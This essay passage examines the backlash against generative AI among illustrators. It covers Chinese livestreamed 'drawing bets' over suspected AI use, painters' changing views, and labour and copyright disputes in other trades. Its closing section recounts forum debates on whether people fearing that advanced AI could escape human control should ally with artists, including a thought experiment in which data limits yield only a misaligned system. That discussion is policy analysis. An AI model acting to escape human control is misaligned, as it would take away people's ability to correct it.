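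So viewers judge for themselves, often wrongly. In an experiment with 12,500 people, also cited by Shen and colleagues, participants correctly sorted AI images from real ones about 62 percent of the time. If viewers with that accuracy looked at 1,000 pictures, 5 of them AI-generated, they would catch 3 and wrongly suspect 378 of the 995 that people made. Even if 220 of the 1,000 were AI-generated, roughly the share among new illustrations on pixiv in late 2022, they would rightly suspect 136 and wrongly suspect 296.

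Most people don't act on a faint suspicion that an image is AI-generated, and artists are better than the public at recognising AI images. Research that Matatov and colleagues summarise found that experts working with automatic detectors did best, while people without art training mostly could not tell AI images from human work. But anyone can comment, and the accused artist has to answer all the comments.

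Artists accused of using AI usually respond with evidence of their drawing process, such as sketches, the separate layers of a digital file, or a sped-up recording of the work. Some post videos on TikTok and Reddit in which they redraw the accused picture or paint a new one. Recordings work as evidence only as long as viewers trust them. In China, some buyers and artists stopped trusting them because they believed AI could fake them too.

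### Drawing for a verdict in China

Chinese buyers of anime-style character art responded with a live trial called the AI *duidu*, or drawing bet. They commission pictures of characters they invented or favourite game characters, on sites such as Mihuashi or directly through social media. They expect artists to oppose AI openly, and they pay partly for the labour and attention an artist puts into their idea.

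Shen and colleagues interviewed 17 women aged 18 to 32 who had taken part in these trials. Eleven had accused someone, five had served as go-betweens and three had been accused, and two of the women had done more than one of these. One go-between recalled that in the earliest trials a group just asked a suspected artist to draw on a livestream. People later added money, so that the artist would not run off and would be compensated if the accusation proved false. Neither side trusted the other to hold the money, so they added a go-between.

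Accusers were often strangers to the artist, and five had first seen the disputed picture in a social media feed rather than buying it. Some cases began when Mihuashi itself flagged a picture as AI-generated. Accusers pointed to eyelashes that bent oddly, extra fingers, a necklace chain that broke off halfway, or a style unlike the artist's earlier work. Several accusers admitted that some human styles look like AI and that popular AI detectors were unreliable.

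A trial usually runs as follows:

1. The accuser makes the suspicion public, and one side proposes a bet. Accused artists did so surprisingly often.
2. The two sides agree on rules, a go-between and a stake, commonly two to three times the artist's price for a commission.
3. The artist draws on a livestream for about two hours. The accuser usually sets a subject that resembles the disputed picture and reveals it only after the stream begins. Some trials also require a camera on the artist's hands and desk.
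4. Established artists and experienced buyers vote on whether the artist used AI for the disputed picture. The go-between announces the result and pays the winner.

In one trial, 157 of 202 voters found against the artist. In another, where each side had put up 800 yuan (about $110), 252 of 287 voted against the artist. The interviewees listed 20 trials in total, though some may be counted more than once. Accusers won ten, eight ended without a result, and two were still going on. None had cleared the artist, and one accuser guessed that only ten or twenty artists had ever cleared their names through a trial.

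This record doesn't show that the accusers were right. One interviewee suggested that people seldom challenge artists whose work looks sound, which would make guilty verdicts common even in a fair system. The researchers also interviewed few accused artists, and those who had won may have had less reason to post about it on the site where the researchers recruited. But the procedure also favours the accuser, because voters know the charge before they watch and many people treat a refusal to take part as a confession.

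The main problem with the trial is that it tests whether the artist could have drawn the picture, not whether she did. A skilled artist who used AI to save time can therefore pass, while an honest one who draws badly in front of a crowd can fail. One accused woman drew for four hours after a day at work while viewers mocked her, and was unhappy with the result. Another thought she only had to finish a drawing by hand, and learned after losing that the voters had been judging something else. Interviewees also described hired stand-ins, go-betweens who took bribes, and one go-between who disappeared with the money.

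An artist who loses forfeits more than the stake. Other members circulate warnings about her, buyers stop ordering, and mass complaints can lead commission sites to withdraw the certification they give to approved artists. One accused artist reported the abuse she received to the police, who opened a case. People who actually cheated can open a new account, so the penalty falls hardest on those who have built a reputation under one name.

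Most interviewees still thought the trials worthwhile, because they saw no better way to restore trust and hoped to deter others from using AI secretly. The trials may deter people even when the verdicts are doubtful, but they harm anyone wrongly accused.

### Five years with the same painters

Members of these communities treat AI use as something a person either does or doesn't do. Professional painters in the same country were meanwhile working out much finer distinctions. For *Where Does the Human End?*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 17 Chinese digital painters the same questions every year from 2021 to 2025. Eleven were professionals when the study began, and 13 took part in all five rounds.

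The painters changed their minds about the quality of AI pictures more than once. In 2021 one of them called the pictures "a toy". In 2022, when they were everywhere, many painters dismissed them as soulless collages. By 2023 some were saving AI pictures for their colour schemes and admitted that they often couldn't tell them from human work. In 2025, six of the 14 painters still answering complained that AI pictures had become monotonous, in some cases because they were too perfect.

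Between 2022 and 2024, as these opinions changed, several painters began using AI to make backgrounds, reference pictures and rough sketches to show clients. Hobbyists could refuse more easily than professionals, who were under the most pressure, both from deadlines and from colleagues who posted AI drafts in the group chat. One professional still believed that his own work looked better but thought this no longer mattered, because a drawing took him ten days and the software a minute.

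The painters' views on copyright, authorship and the value of labour changed much less. Those who used AI in 2024 still worried about who owned the results and whether artists could refuse to have their work scraped. Some used AI for only part of a picture. One hobbyist always sketches by hand, uses AI for the base colours, then corrects what looks wrong and does the final pass herself, because otherwise the drawing wouldn't feel like hers. A professional uses AI for backgrounds but never for a character's face.

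Limits on AI use did not protect every artist. One illustrator now produces three or four concept drawings a day instead of one a week, for about the same pay, and clients ask for more revisions because she works quickly. A design student who had called AI pictures gibberish in 2022 said in 2025 that he no longer knew what he had to offer.

Seventeen painters are too few to represent a profession, and those in Chinese game studios and online publishing work under unusual pressure for speed. But a single survey would have missed the pattern, because it would have found either disgust in 2022 or grudging interest a year later. As the images improved, the objections that lasted were those that had never depended on poor image quality.

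That is a problem for many of the Reddit rules, which are based on the low quality of AI images. Better generators weaken that reason, but not the complaint that someone trained the model without permission or passed off its images as hand-drawn.

### What artists agree on

Artists agree most widely that developers should ask before training on their work. In the survey for Glaze, many respondents objected less to AI art itself than to scraping without permission or payment, and one said she would have "no problem" if artists were asked and paid. Most of the British artists who answered DACS's surveys felt the same. Communities can't enforce this with posting rules, because developers don't need to post there to train on artists' work.

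There is also a fairly firm norm against presenting a generated picture as hand-drawn, at least in communities where people admire or buy drawings. Members who otherwise disagree about AI share this norm, since even an enthusiast can accept that a buyer who pays for two days of someone's labour should get it. In the Chinese commission communities, Shen and colleagues found that misrepresented labour worried members more than AI did.

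Between a wholly generated picture and one drawn entirely by hand, agreement runs out:

- **References.** Painters in the five-year study used AI pictures for poses, colours and ideas. Members of the commission communities argue over whether this counts as AI use, and over tracing and automated brushes as well.
- **Backgrounds.** Newgrounds and PurplePort made exceptions for AI backgrounds, but a buyer who commissioned the whole picture may feel cheated.
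- **Text tools.** Some artists who avoid image generators will let a chatbot draft an email to a client, while others refuse all of it.

Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*. Eight never used generative AI and six rarely did. The artists regarded refusal as something they do together to defend an art that depends on community, though some saw artistic possibilities in the strange pictures that image models can produce.

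Much of this disagreement arises because people object for different reasons, so those who vote for the same ban can still disagree about nearly every hard case under it. Someone who objects to training without consent has the same reason to refuse a chatbot trained on scraped text, and as much reason to reject an AI reference picture as an AI painting. Someone who objects to deception can accept an AI background if it is disclosed, and will hardly mind an AI-written email to a client. Someone who dislikes how AI pictures look may stop objecting when they look better.

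*Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) covers 122,000 Reddit conversations in 80 creative communities from April 2022 to February 2025. Most were about how to use AI tools, and discussion of ethics surged only around major events. The sample includes communities for AI art, so it can't show how many artists object to AI. The findings suggest that a norm against AI is strong in some online communities and barely present in others.

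### What it costs to be honest

In 2023, Glaze needed about seven minutes to protect one picture on an ordinary processor, so an artist with 2,000 pictures would have had to leave a computer running for about ten days. Its changes are also most visible on flat colours and smooth backgrounds, which puts many cartoonists at a disadvantage. Artists can post less instead, but that can do more harm. In the Glaze survey, 53 percent of the artists who posted online expected to remove work or post less of it, and over half of those thought that this would seriously affect their careers.

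Proving authorship is also unpaid work. Artists now keep sketches, project files and recordings in case someone challenges them. An artist who accepts a live trial draws a second picture without pay to defend the first, and stakes two or three times her fee. If she wins, the stake compensates her, but the accusation remains online, and Shen and colleagues found few ways for a community to repair the reputation of someone it had wrongly accused.

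Checking for AI use also affects how artists draw. During trials, some artists avoided correcting their lines because a correction might look suspicious. Outside trials, accusers treat a change in an artist's style as one sign of AI use, which gives illustrators who want to avoid trouble a reason not to try anything new.

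## Whether the same sequence appeared in other trades

Between 2022 and 2024, generative models also reached programmers, screenwriters, actors, musicians, authors and researchers. If the artists' experience is a guide to how people bargain over AI, the same sequence should appear in at least some of these trades.

### Five claims that could fail

The image case suggests five claims about what happens when a generative model reaches a trade:

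- **Communities run by their members ban AI work before companies do.** Newgrounds and Fur Affinity acted before Getty. A trade counts against the claim if a company moved first or if nobody banned anything.
- **Commercial platforms lift their bans once they have a licensed AI product.** Shutterstock announced that it would sell DALL-E pictures five weeks after it began removing AI ones. A platform counts against the claim if it lifts a ban without such a product, or keeps the ban after launching one.
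- **Deals come before court rulings.** Shutterstock sold training data four years before any judge ruled on an image generator. A trade counts against the claim if developers paid only after a judge had ruled on training there.
- **Owners of large catalogues receive money before individual makers do.** The stock libraries have contracts, and most illustrators have nothing. A trade counts against the claim if makers received money first or at the same time.
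- **Disclosure rules outlast bans.** Steam and Kickstarter both settled on disclosure. A ban that survives counts against the claim.

The image case can't test these claims because they came from it, and it doesn't fit all of them well. Getty kept refusing contributors' AI pictures after it launched its own generator. Valve allowed AI pictures on Steam though it had no generator to sell, and Newgrounds has kept its ban.

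### Programmers

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within days Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, banned answers written with it. The volunteer moderators wrote that ChatGPT was wrong so often that its answers were "substantially harmful to the site", as quoted in VICE's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers*. The answers were also convincing, so someone who knew the subject had to read each one to find any mistakes.

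Stack Overflow belongs to Stack Exchange, a network of 173 question-and-answer sites. Members elect the moderators, but a company owns the network. *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company privately asked moderators on 29 May 2023 to stop flagging AI content, then published a policy the next day that conflicted with what it had told them. The public version asked for a "very strict standard of evidence" before moderators suspended anyone for posting AI answers, because the company considered neither their intuition nor automatic detectors reliable (IT Brew, *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow*, 2023). Its doubt about intuition was reasonable, given how badly people identify AI pictures. The moderators stopped work on 5 June, and spam piled up on the larger sites until the two sides negotiated an agreement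 that summer.

Wu and colleagues read 2,070 messages about the strike and interviewed 14 people. They concluded that AI set off the strike but did not cause it alone. Many members had distrusted the company since 2019, when it removed a well-known moderator without a clear explanation. One former moderator said that if the AI dispute had happened in 2015, "I don't think a strike would have occurred". The researchers recruited partly through a chat server the strikers had set up, so people with old grievances may be overrepresented. Still, DeviantArt and ArtStation also had members who already doubted the owners, and AI may have turned that distrust into protest there too.

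In May 2024 Stack Overflow gave OpenAI access to its archive of more than 59 million questions and answers (OpenAI's *API Partnership with Stack Overflow*). Some users deleted or altered their old answers in protest, and the company suspended them, according to ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers*. The people who wrote the answers were promised attribution but received no payment.

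The deal came nine months before the first US ruling on whether fair use covers AI training data, which Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* dates to 11 February 2025. But the programmers' case contradicts the claim that platforms lift bans once they have something licensed to sell. The company weakened enforcement a year before the OpenAI deal and kept its rule against posting AI-written answers afterward.

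### Screenwriters and actors

Screenwriters bargained over AI rather than banning it themselves. The Writers Guild of America asked the studios to agree that AI would not write or rewrite scripts and that nobody would train models on members' work. The studios offered annual meetings about technology instead. The writers went on strike on 2 May 2023 and stayed out for 148 days.

Under the contract that ended the strike, nothing an AI model writes counts as a writer's work, so a studio can't use a generated draft to reduce a writer's pay or credit. A studio can't require a writer to use AI, but a writer may use it if the studio agrees. A studio must also tell writers when material it gives them is AI-generated. The contract left open whether training on members' scripts is lawful, and the guild kept the right to argue that it isn't.

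The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck from 14 July to 9 November. Its contract requires studios to obtain an actor's consent before making a digital replica and to pay for using it. A studio that wants to use a wholly synthetic performer has to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain.

The unions won these terms in months, whereas the artists have waited almost four years for a ruling. The unions had an advantage that illustrators lacked, because their strikes stopped new films and series. Most illustrators are self-employed, and American competition law generally treats independent contractors who agree on fees together as a cartel. Although illustrators could protest on ArtStation, they could not legally negotiate with their clients as a group.

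The actors' terms count against the claim that catalogue owners receive money first, because actors secured a right to individual payment. However, that right covers replicas of themselves, not training. The screen contracts came before any ruling on AI training, but this only weakly supports the claim about deals, because no court had been asked about scripts.

### Music

Suno and Udio make whole songs, with vocals and lyrics, from a written description. The three major record labels, Universal, Warner and Sony, sued both companies in June 2024. Suno acknowledged in court that its training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, according to Planet Money's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026).

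Universal settled with Udio in late October 2025. Warner settled with Udio in mid-November and with Suno a few days later. On 9 September 2026 Suno launched its v6 models in partnership with Warner and two other music companies, BMG and Believe, and said it would retire its earlier models (Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026)). Suno can retire them because, unlike Stable Diffusion, they run only on its own servers.

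The partnership did not satisfy the other labels, and within ten days Universal and Sony sued again, arguing that Suno had found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music, according to *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026).

When these deals were signed, no US judge had ruled on whether training a music generator is fair use. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment in UMG Recordings v. Suno pushed back* (2026) reported that the court had postponed that question in the labels' case until January 2027. On 31 July 2026, nine months after Universal's first settlement, a Munich court ruled that Suno had no right to use songs represented by GEMA, the German society that collects fees for composers. It ordered Suno to pay damages and disclose its revenue. Suno can appeal, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno loses copyright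 infringement lawsuit brought by GEMA in Germany*.

Musicians are still arguing about their share. On 5 June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians sued Universal and Warner for licensing recordings to the AI companies "without compensation or credit" to the members who played on them (Music Business Worldwide, *Musicians’ union sues UMG and Warner Music*). The union cites a clause in its contract that requires payment for new uses of a recording, but the labels say the contract doesn't cover AI payments. Independent musicians, who have no label to bargain for them, have brought their own class actions. More than 1,300 people had joined by July (Boisvert, 2026, *Class Action Lawyers Fight for Indie Artists Exploited by Generative AI Training*).

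Musicians can also lose money in a way that illustrators don't. Streaming services divide a share of their subscription income among all the songs people play. If a service shares out $100 million for 10 billion plays, each play earns one cent. If listeners then add a billion plays of AI songs, and nobody new subscribes, each play earns about 0.91 cents. Human musicians lose about 9 percent of this income even if their own songs are played as often as before and no AI song resembles them. A training licence pays only the owners of the music that the developer copied, so it would not fix this.

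### Authors

Some publishers offered authors money for AI training early on. In November 2024 HarperCollins invited some of its authors to let an AI company train on a book for three years, paying the author and the publisher $2,500 each. But the largest payment came after a June 2025 ruling in a case three authors had brought against Anthropic. Judge William Alsup ruled that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use but that downloading millions of books from pirate sites was not (Dynamoi's *AI Fair Use Rulings Give Music Labels New Ammunition vs Suno* (2025)).

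Anthropic had therefore won on training but still faced a trial over the pirated copies. US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each registered work, and the highest figure is for deliberate infringement. For about 500,000 books, damages would total between $375 million and $75 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book, in instalments until September 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *News April 06 2026* (2026).

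The price per book is about 50,000 times what Getty's late-2025 contracts brought in per picture, which was 6 cents if spread evenly over its library. The comparison is little help in judging what training data is worth, because Anthropic was settling the authors' claim for past piracy, not buying the right to train in future. Only works with a registered copyright counted, as in the artists' lawsuit.

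Individual authors shared in the settlement with their publishers, so the claim that catalogue owners receive money first does not hold here. The claim that deals come before rulings also fails, at least for the money that mattered most.

The claim about bans is no better supported. In February 2023 the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* closed to submissions after receiving hundreds of machine-written stories. It reopened the following month but still refused AI writing. The editor who made that decision runs a magazine, not a members' community. That September, Amazon instead began asking self-publishing authors whether AI had written their books, and limited each author to three new titles a day.

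### Research publishing

In January 2023, the machine learning conference ICML barred papers containing text written by a language model, except where the text was part of an experiment. The journal *Science* banned AI-written text the same month, but by November it had replaced the ban with a rule that authors must disclose their use of AI. The change at *Science* is the clearest case outside art of a disclosure rule replacing a ban.

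Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, follow that kind of rule. They report that Claude Code and Codex, two AI coding assistants, drafted text, wrote the analysis code and searched the literature, and they take responsibility for the result. Readers of a labour-economics paper can accept this more easily than a person who commissioned a hand-drawn portrait, because they care much more about whether the findings are right than about who wrote them up.

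But disclosure doesn't reduce the number of papers. On 1 October 2026 arXiv, the server where researchers post papers before journals review them, limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the cap a stopgap. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

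arXiv's cap of two papers a month applies equally to people who use AI and people who don't, so arXiv doesn't have to work out which submissions were made with AI, as Stack Overflow's moderators and Getty did. But the cap affects only people who want to post more than that. Submissions rose again in October, to 42,152, as Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

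Academic publishers also sold their archives early. In May 2024 Informa, which owns the publisher Taylor & Francis, announced a deal with Microsoft initially worth more than $10 million. Many researchers whose papers the deal covered learned of it from the news.

### How the claims scored

| Claim | Programmers | Screenwriters and actors | Music | Authors | Research publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
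| Members ban before companies do | holds | fails: unions bargained | fails: labels sued | fails: a magazine acted | holds |
| Platforms lift bans once they have a licensed product | fails | no ban to lift | no ban to lift | no test | no test |
| Deals come before rulings | holds | holds, with no case pending | holds | mixed: largest payment came after | holds |
| Catalogue owners receive money first | holds | fails for actors | holds | fails | holds |
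| Disclosure outlasts bans | fails | no ban | no ban | mixed | holds at *Science* |

Deals came before rulings almost everywhere, mostly because courts are slow. A company can sign a licence in a few months, while the artists are still waiting for a first ruling on the merits. The authors' case against Anthropic is the exception, partly because its judge ruled quickly.

Catalogue owners received money first where one company controlled access to many people's work and nobody bargained for the makers. Stack Overflow, Informa and the record labels were all in that position. Actors had a union and authors had a class action, and both did better than session musicians or the people who wrote Stack Overflow's answers. A more accurate claim may be that money goes first to whoever can license many works at once. That claim comes from these cases, so it needs testing on other trades, such as news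 photography or voice acting.

Member-run bans appeared where unpaid volunteers had to read whatever people sent in, as at Stack Overflow and ICML. Record labels and film studios don't depend on volunteers to sort submissions, and their disputes over AI did not begin with a ban.

No evidence from outside the image case supports the claim that platforms lift bans once they have a licensed product. The claim probably generalises too much from Shutterstock.

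### Why these are not five separate tests

OpenAI bought training data from Shutterstock, licensed Stack Overflow's archive and later signed with Getty. Anthropic settled with the authors while defending a suit from music publishers. In October 2026 the music company Reservoir sued Anthropic and Suno in the same court on the same day, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno and Anthropic sued by Reservoir over songs by Joni Mitchell* (2026). A developer that has signed one licence can adapt the contract for the next trade.

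The cases also share lawyers. Joseph Saveri and Matthew Butterick sued over GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, on behalf of programmers in November 2022. They filed the artists' case in January 2023 and sued OpenAI and Meta on behalf of authors that summer. Programmers therefore sued before artists did, and the artists' complaint partly adapted an argument about code. In Germany, Pinsent Masons notes, GEMA won against both OpenAI and Suno in the same Munich court.

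Judges and plaintiffs also borrow from other cases. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Saylor grants extension in UMG v. Suno* (2025), only three US judges had ruled on fair use in AI training by October 2025, so lawyers in every trade were studying the same rulings. Alsup's distinction between training and piracy was especially useful to the labels, who now accuse Suno of ripping songs from YouTube by getting around its technical protections. Judge Dennis Saylor allowed that claim, and two days later he relied on that ruling to let independent musicians make the same claim (Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artists’ proposed class action against Suno*).

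People also carried the arguments from one trade to another. In July 2023 Karla Ortiz testified to a US Senate subcommittee beside Universal Music Group's general counsel and a policy executive from Stability AI. *Stack Overflow bans users en masse for rebelling against OpenAI partnership*, a commentary on the Stack Overflow deal, guessed that Valve had likewise let AI art onto Steam for money from an AI company, though Valve had announced no such deal.

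This overlap makes the successes in the table weaker evidence. A claim with an even chance of holding in any one trade by luck would hold in four independent trades one time in 16. If the same few developers and lawyers are behind most of the events, so that there are only two independent cases, it would hold in both one time in 4. The failures are less affected, because a claim that fails even among trades that copy one another probably isn't a general rule.

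### The musicians' ban of 1942

The musicians' union that sued Universal and Warner in 2026 had fought over a copying technology before. In the 1930s, radio stations and jukeboxes increasingly played records where bands had once played live, and musicians usually earned only their fee for the recording session. In 1940, a federal appeals court ruled that the bandleader Paul Whiteman could not stop radio stations from playing records they had bought.

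Copyright law didn't help the musicians, and the union's president, James Petrillo, forbade members to make records starting on 1 August 1942. The companies had stockpiled recordings, and they also recorded singers with vocal groups, since most singers weren't in the union. Decca signed an agreement in September 1943. Victor and Columbia did not sign until November 1944, more than two years after the ban began.

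The companies agreed to pay a royalty on each record into a union fund, which hired musicians to give free public concerts. Unlike any of the AI deals described above, this arrangement paid musicians who had lost work, whether or not they had played on a record.

The musicians succeeded because the record companies needed new performances and the union represented most of the people who could give them. Film studios were in much the same position in 2023. But image developers had already copied the pictures, so illustrators who stopped uploading could only deprive them of future work. Even the musicians' gain did not last in its original form, because in 1947 Congress outlawed funds that a union controlled alone. The union had to strike again in 1948 before an independent trustee took over the fund.

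The ban fits the claim that members act before companies do, though Petrillo's members withheld their own labour rather than refusing other people's work. It contradicts the claim that deals come before rulings, because the musicians turned to a ban after losing in court.

### Whether artists were hit first

Translators faced machine competition long before artists did. Google released its translation service as an app in 2010. Llanos-Paredes and Frey found that, across 695 local labour markets in the United States, translator employment did worse where more people used the app. Google built its first transformer, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, for translation in 2017. By 2023 human translators had competed with such systems for more than five years, according to Understanding AI's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI*.

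Artists may still have been the first to feel the effects of the newer generative models, but not by long, since Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022 and ChatGPT in November. Freelance job posts for writing then fell further than those for image work. According to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*, the freelance study that found a 17 percent drop in posts for graphic design and 3D modelling also found drops of 30 percent for writing and 21 percent for software and web development.

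Newer figures show the same trend. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), by economists at OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, compares ChatGPT conversations with job posts. From the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2025, content-writing posts fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall. Over the following year, art and illustration's share of posts fell from 1.24 to 1.10 percent, a drop of about a ninth. Content writing's share fell by nearly a third, while video and animation's rose by about a sixth.

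Both companies benefit if people believe that AI rearranges work without destroying it, and a share of posts can't show whether the total rose or fell. But the ranking of writing below illustration agrees with the earlier study, which neither company produced.

The best evidence about employees concerns young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses payroll records covering millions of American workers. In its August 2026 revision, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11 percent since November 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, and had grown by about 10 percent in less exposed occupations. Employment in the exposed group is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace, compared with 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no such gap.

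*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) does not confidently attribute the gap to AI. It reports that the gap shrinks after accounting for education, and that some of the divergence began before people used generative AI widely. But the gap remains in several other checks, including leaving out technology firms and accounting for interest rates and remote work.

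Meng and Chen, who disclosed their AI assistants, give a stronger reason for doubt. They used government employment records to compare young and older workers in industries exposed to AI and in other industries. On this measure, young workers in exposed industries had recently fallen behind by about 16 percent. The same comparison with the same industry groups showed falls of about 15 percent after the 2001 recession and 18 percent after the 2008–2009 recession, before generative AI existed. Exposed industries also shed older workers in those recessions, while in the recent period older workers' jobs held steady or grew slightly. That difference fits an effect of AI on junior work, but Meng and Chen can't separate that effect from other causes.

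Other research is split. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) lists studies from the United States and Sweden that find fewer young workers or less hiring in occupations exposed to AI, and others that find no distinct drop after language models arrived. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites two national studies, from Denmark and the United States, that found no effect on overall employment.

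Artists were therefore early, but translators were earlier, and writers lost more freelance work within a year of ChatGPT's release. In the trades hit soonest, clients order text and pictures one job at a time, and *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites research that found the falls in writing and translation were sharpest among short-term jobs. A client can stop ordering without dismissing anyone. The gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among young employees also came mainly from reduced hiring, with little sign of more dismissals.

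## What the episode can forecast about more capable AI

In December 2022, some people who feared that advanced AI might escape human control and cause a catastrophe considered joining forces with the many artists who also wanted to hold AI back. Their argument was an early attempt to predict the politics of more capable AI from the artists' protest, and events have since tested parts of it.

### Barnett's case against an alliance

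In the same month as the ArtStation protest, Matthew Barnett posted *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* on the forum LessWrong. (The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s.) He argued against joining the artists. He sympathised with those who would lose income, but he thought nearly free, personalised entertainment was too valuable to give up. His friends mostly agreed about that, but some wanted to back the artists' policies anyway, because slower AI would leave more time for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

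His argument has five steps:

1. AI progress depends on computing power, data and better algorithms. A law that blocks one of them leaves the others running.
2. What a law blocks affects the kind of AI that developers build, and some kinds are easier to align than others.
3. Artists are not trying to prevent human extinction, so the laws they want would make AI safer only by coincidence.
4. Some of those laws could do harm. If developers could train only on work whose copyright had expired, a model might resemble someone from over 95 years ago, and researchers might lose access to data they need for alignment.
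5. Countries find it hard to replace a bad set of rules once they have it. "Better than nothing" is therefore a poor reason to support a law, unless there will be no other chance.

Barnett did not object to people who said, for their own reasons, that AI should slow down. When a commenter called his advice vague, he said that he wouldn't, for example, endorse funding the artists' lobbying campaign.

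As an exception, he thought that helping friendly groups pass badly designed laws would be "desperate, but sensible" if very powerful AI was less than five years away. With more time, he expected better opportunities, because people naturally care about extinction and would worry about it more as AI improved.

### What the replies disputed

Several commenters thought Barnett was attacking a position nobody held. They argued that cooperating with artists on one law doesn't mean adopting everything they want, and that the artists were asking for less than he supposed. Most artists wanted developers to get consent or pay, much as the music industry already expected. One commenter asked whether Dance Diffusion, a music generator whose makers had to be more careful about copyright, was any less aligned than Stable Diffusion.

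They also disagreed about what limits on data would do. One commenter thought that any strict limit would clearly slow AI down, while the harm to alignment research was speculative. Another pointed out that the data most useful for alignment, such as people's ratings of a model's answers, is mostly not public anyway. On Barnett's side, one commenter argued that models pick up human values by imitating what people write, so fewer writers would mean a narrower range of values. Another feared that copyright law would hold back careful Western developers but not reckless ones elsewhere.

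The most careful reply compared three amounts of data and computing power:

- **D** is enough to build very powerful AI with the right algorithms, if nobody tries to align it.
- **A** is enough to build an aligned version, which costs more.
- **M** is enough for today's cruder methods to arrive at very powerful AI by brute force. The commenter expected such a system to be misaligned.

The commenter guessed that D is smaller than A, and A smaller than M. Suppose they are 10, 20 and 50 units. A legal limit of 30 is ideal, because it allows a careful project to succeed but not a brute-force one. A limit of 5 stops everyone and buys time, but raising it later to 15 produces the worst case, in which developers can build only the unaligned version. A stricter law is therefore not always safer, as Barnett had said. Nobody knows the real values, though, and the commenter came to no firm conclusion.

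Other replies were about politics. On another forum, a commenter who had organised climate protests expected opposition to AI to keep growing regardless of who allied with whom. The organiser thought that angry people who had lost their jobs would get laws passed with or without help, and that the laws would be worse if nobody concerned about catastrophe had talked to them. The organiser advised taking a decent proposal to the artists, explaining how it would solve their problem, and working with whoever said yes. A LessWrong commenter added that people worried about extinction would probably be outnumbered by unemployed creative workers, and could hope to have a say in the rules but not to control them.

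The organiser was right that opposition would grow. The dispute about data is still open, because no major economy has restricted developers to training on public-domain work. Paying for data has not obviously slowed any developer. Anthropic agreed to the largest copyright settlement of all in 2025, but in November 2026 the research group METR estimated that the pace of AI improvement at the company had doubled in a year, largely because AI was speeding up its own development (Irwin, Hashim and Ford 2026, *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*).

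Barnett was right that other chances to regulate would come, since American legislators were drafting safety laws for the most capable models by 2026. But his five-year period ends in December 2027. If AI keeps improving at the pace METR describes, his exception may apply to the period his advice was about.

### Miller's forecast of a moral backlash

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller made a bolder forecast in a 2023 essay for a contest about whether anyone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people in all areas, by 2043. Forecasters usually asked how hard the technical problems were and assumed that talent and money would keep coming. Miller thought both depended on AI's reputation. If enough people lost jobs to AI, or were disgusted by its use in pornography or violence, they might come to see AI research as evil.

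Stigma would then spread from person to person and from company to company. Miller expected it to work in four ways:

- **Talent.** Researchers would leave for other technical jobs to avoid being shunned.
- **Money.** Investors would treat AI like tobacco or weapons, and a large company that owned an AI laboratory would be tainted along with it.
- **Suppliers.** Banks, lawyers, landlords and sellers of computing power would turn AI companies away.
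- **Laws.** Governments would find it easy to restrict something that voters already condemned, as they had with chemical weapons and human cloning.

The backlash came well within Miller's twenty years. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) lists protests in India, Britain and France, American students who booed graduation speakers for mentioning AI, and temporary halts to data-centre construction in San Francisco, New York State and Thailand. The movement has been mostly peaceful, as Miller expected, but activists threw acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam and vandalised Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal.

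The stigma has not worked in the way he described. Wealthy people in the industry still publicly support it. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that two venture capitalists gave $25 million each to a campaign network that opposes most AI regulation, and that OpenAI's president and his wife gave another $25 million. Technology shares fell after the November elections because investors feared that data centres would take longer to build, not because they had moral objections. Driving away researchers would also hurt a company less if AI already does part of their work.

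Of the responses forecast here, laws have come closest to happening. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term halts could affect about 45 percent of the data-centre capacity that companies plan to add in the United States.

Artists' communities could punish a member who used AI, but they had no way to shame Stability AI into stopping. Their experience could have suggested that individual writers would also be shamed over AI use, as has since happened. Luccioni and LaCroix describe authors who lost book deals, prize nominations and jobs over suspected AI use, and report that Black and other nonwhite authors were disproportionately affected.

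### Was it a moral panic?

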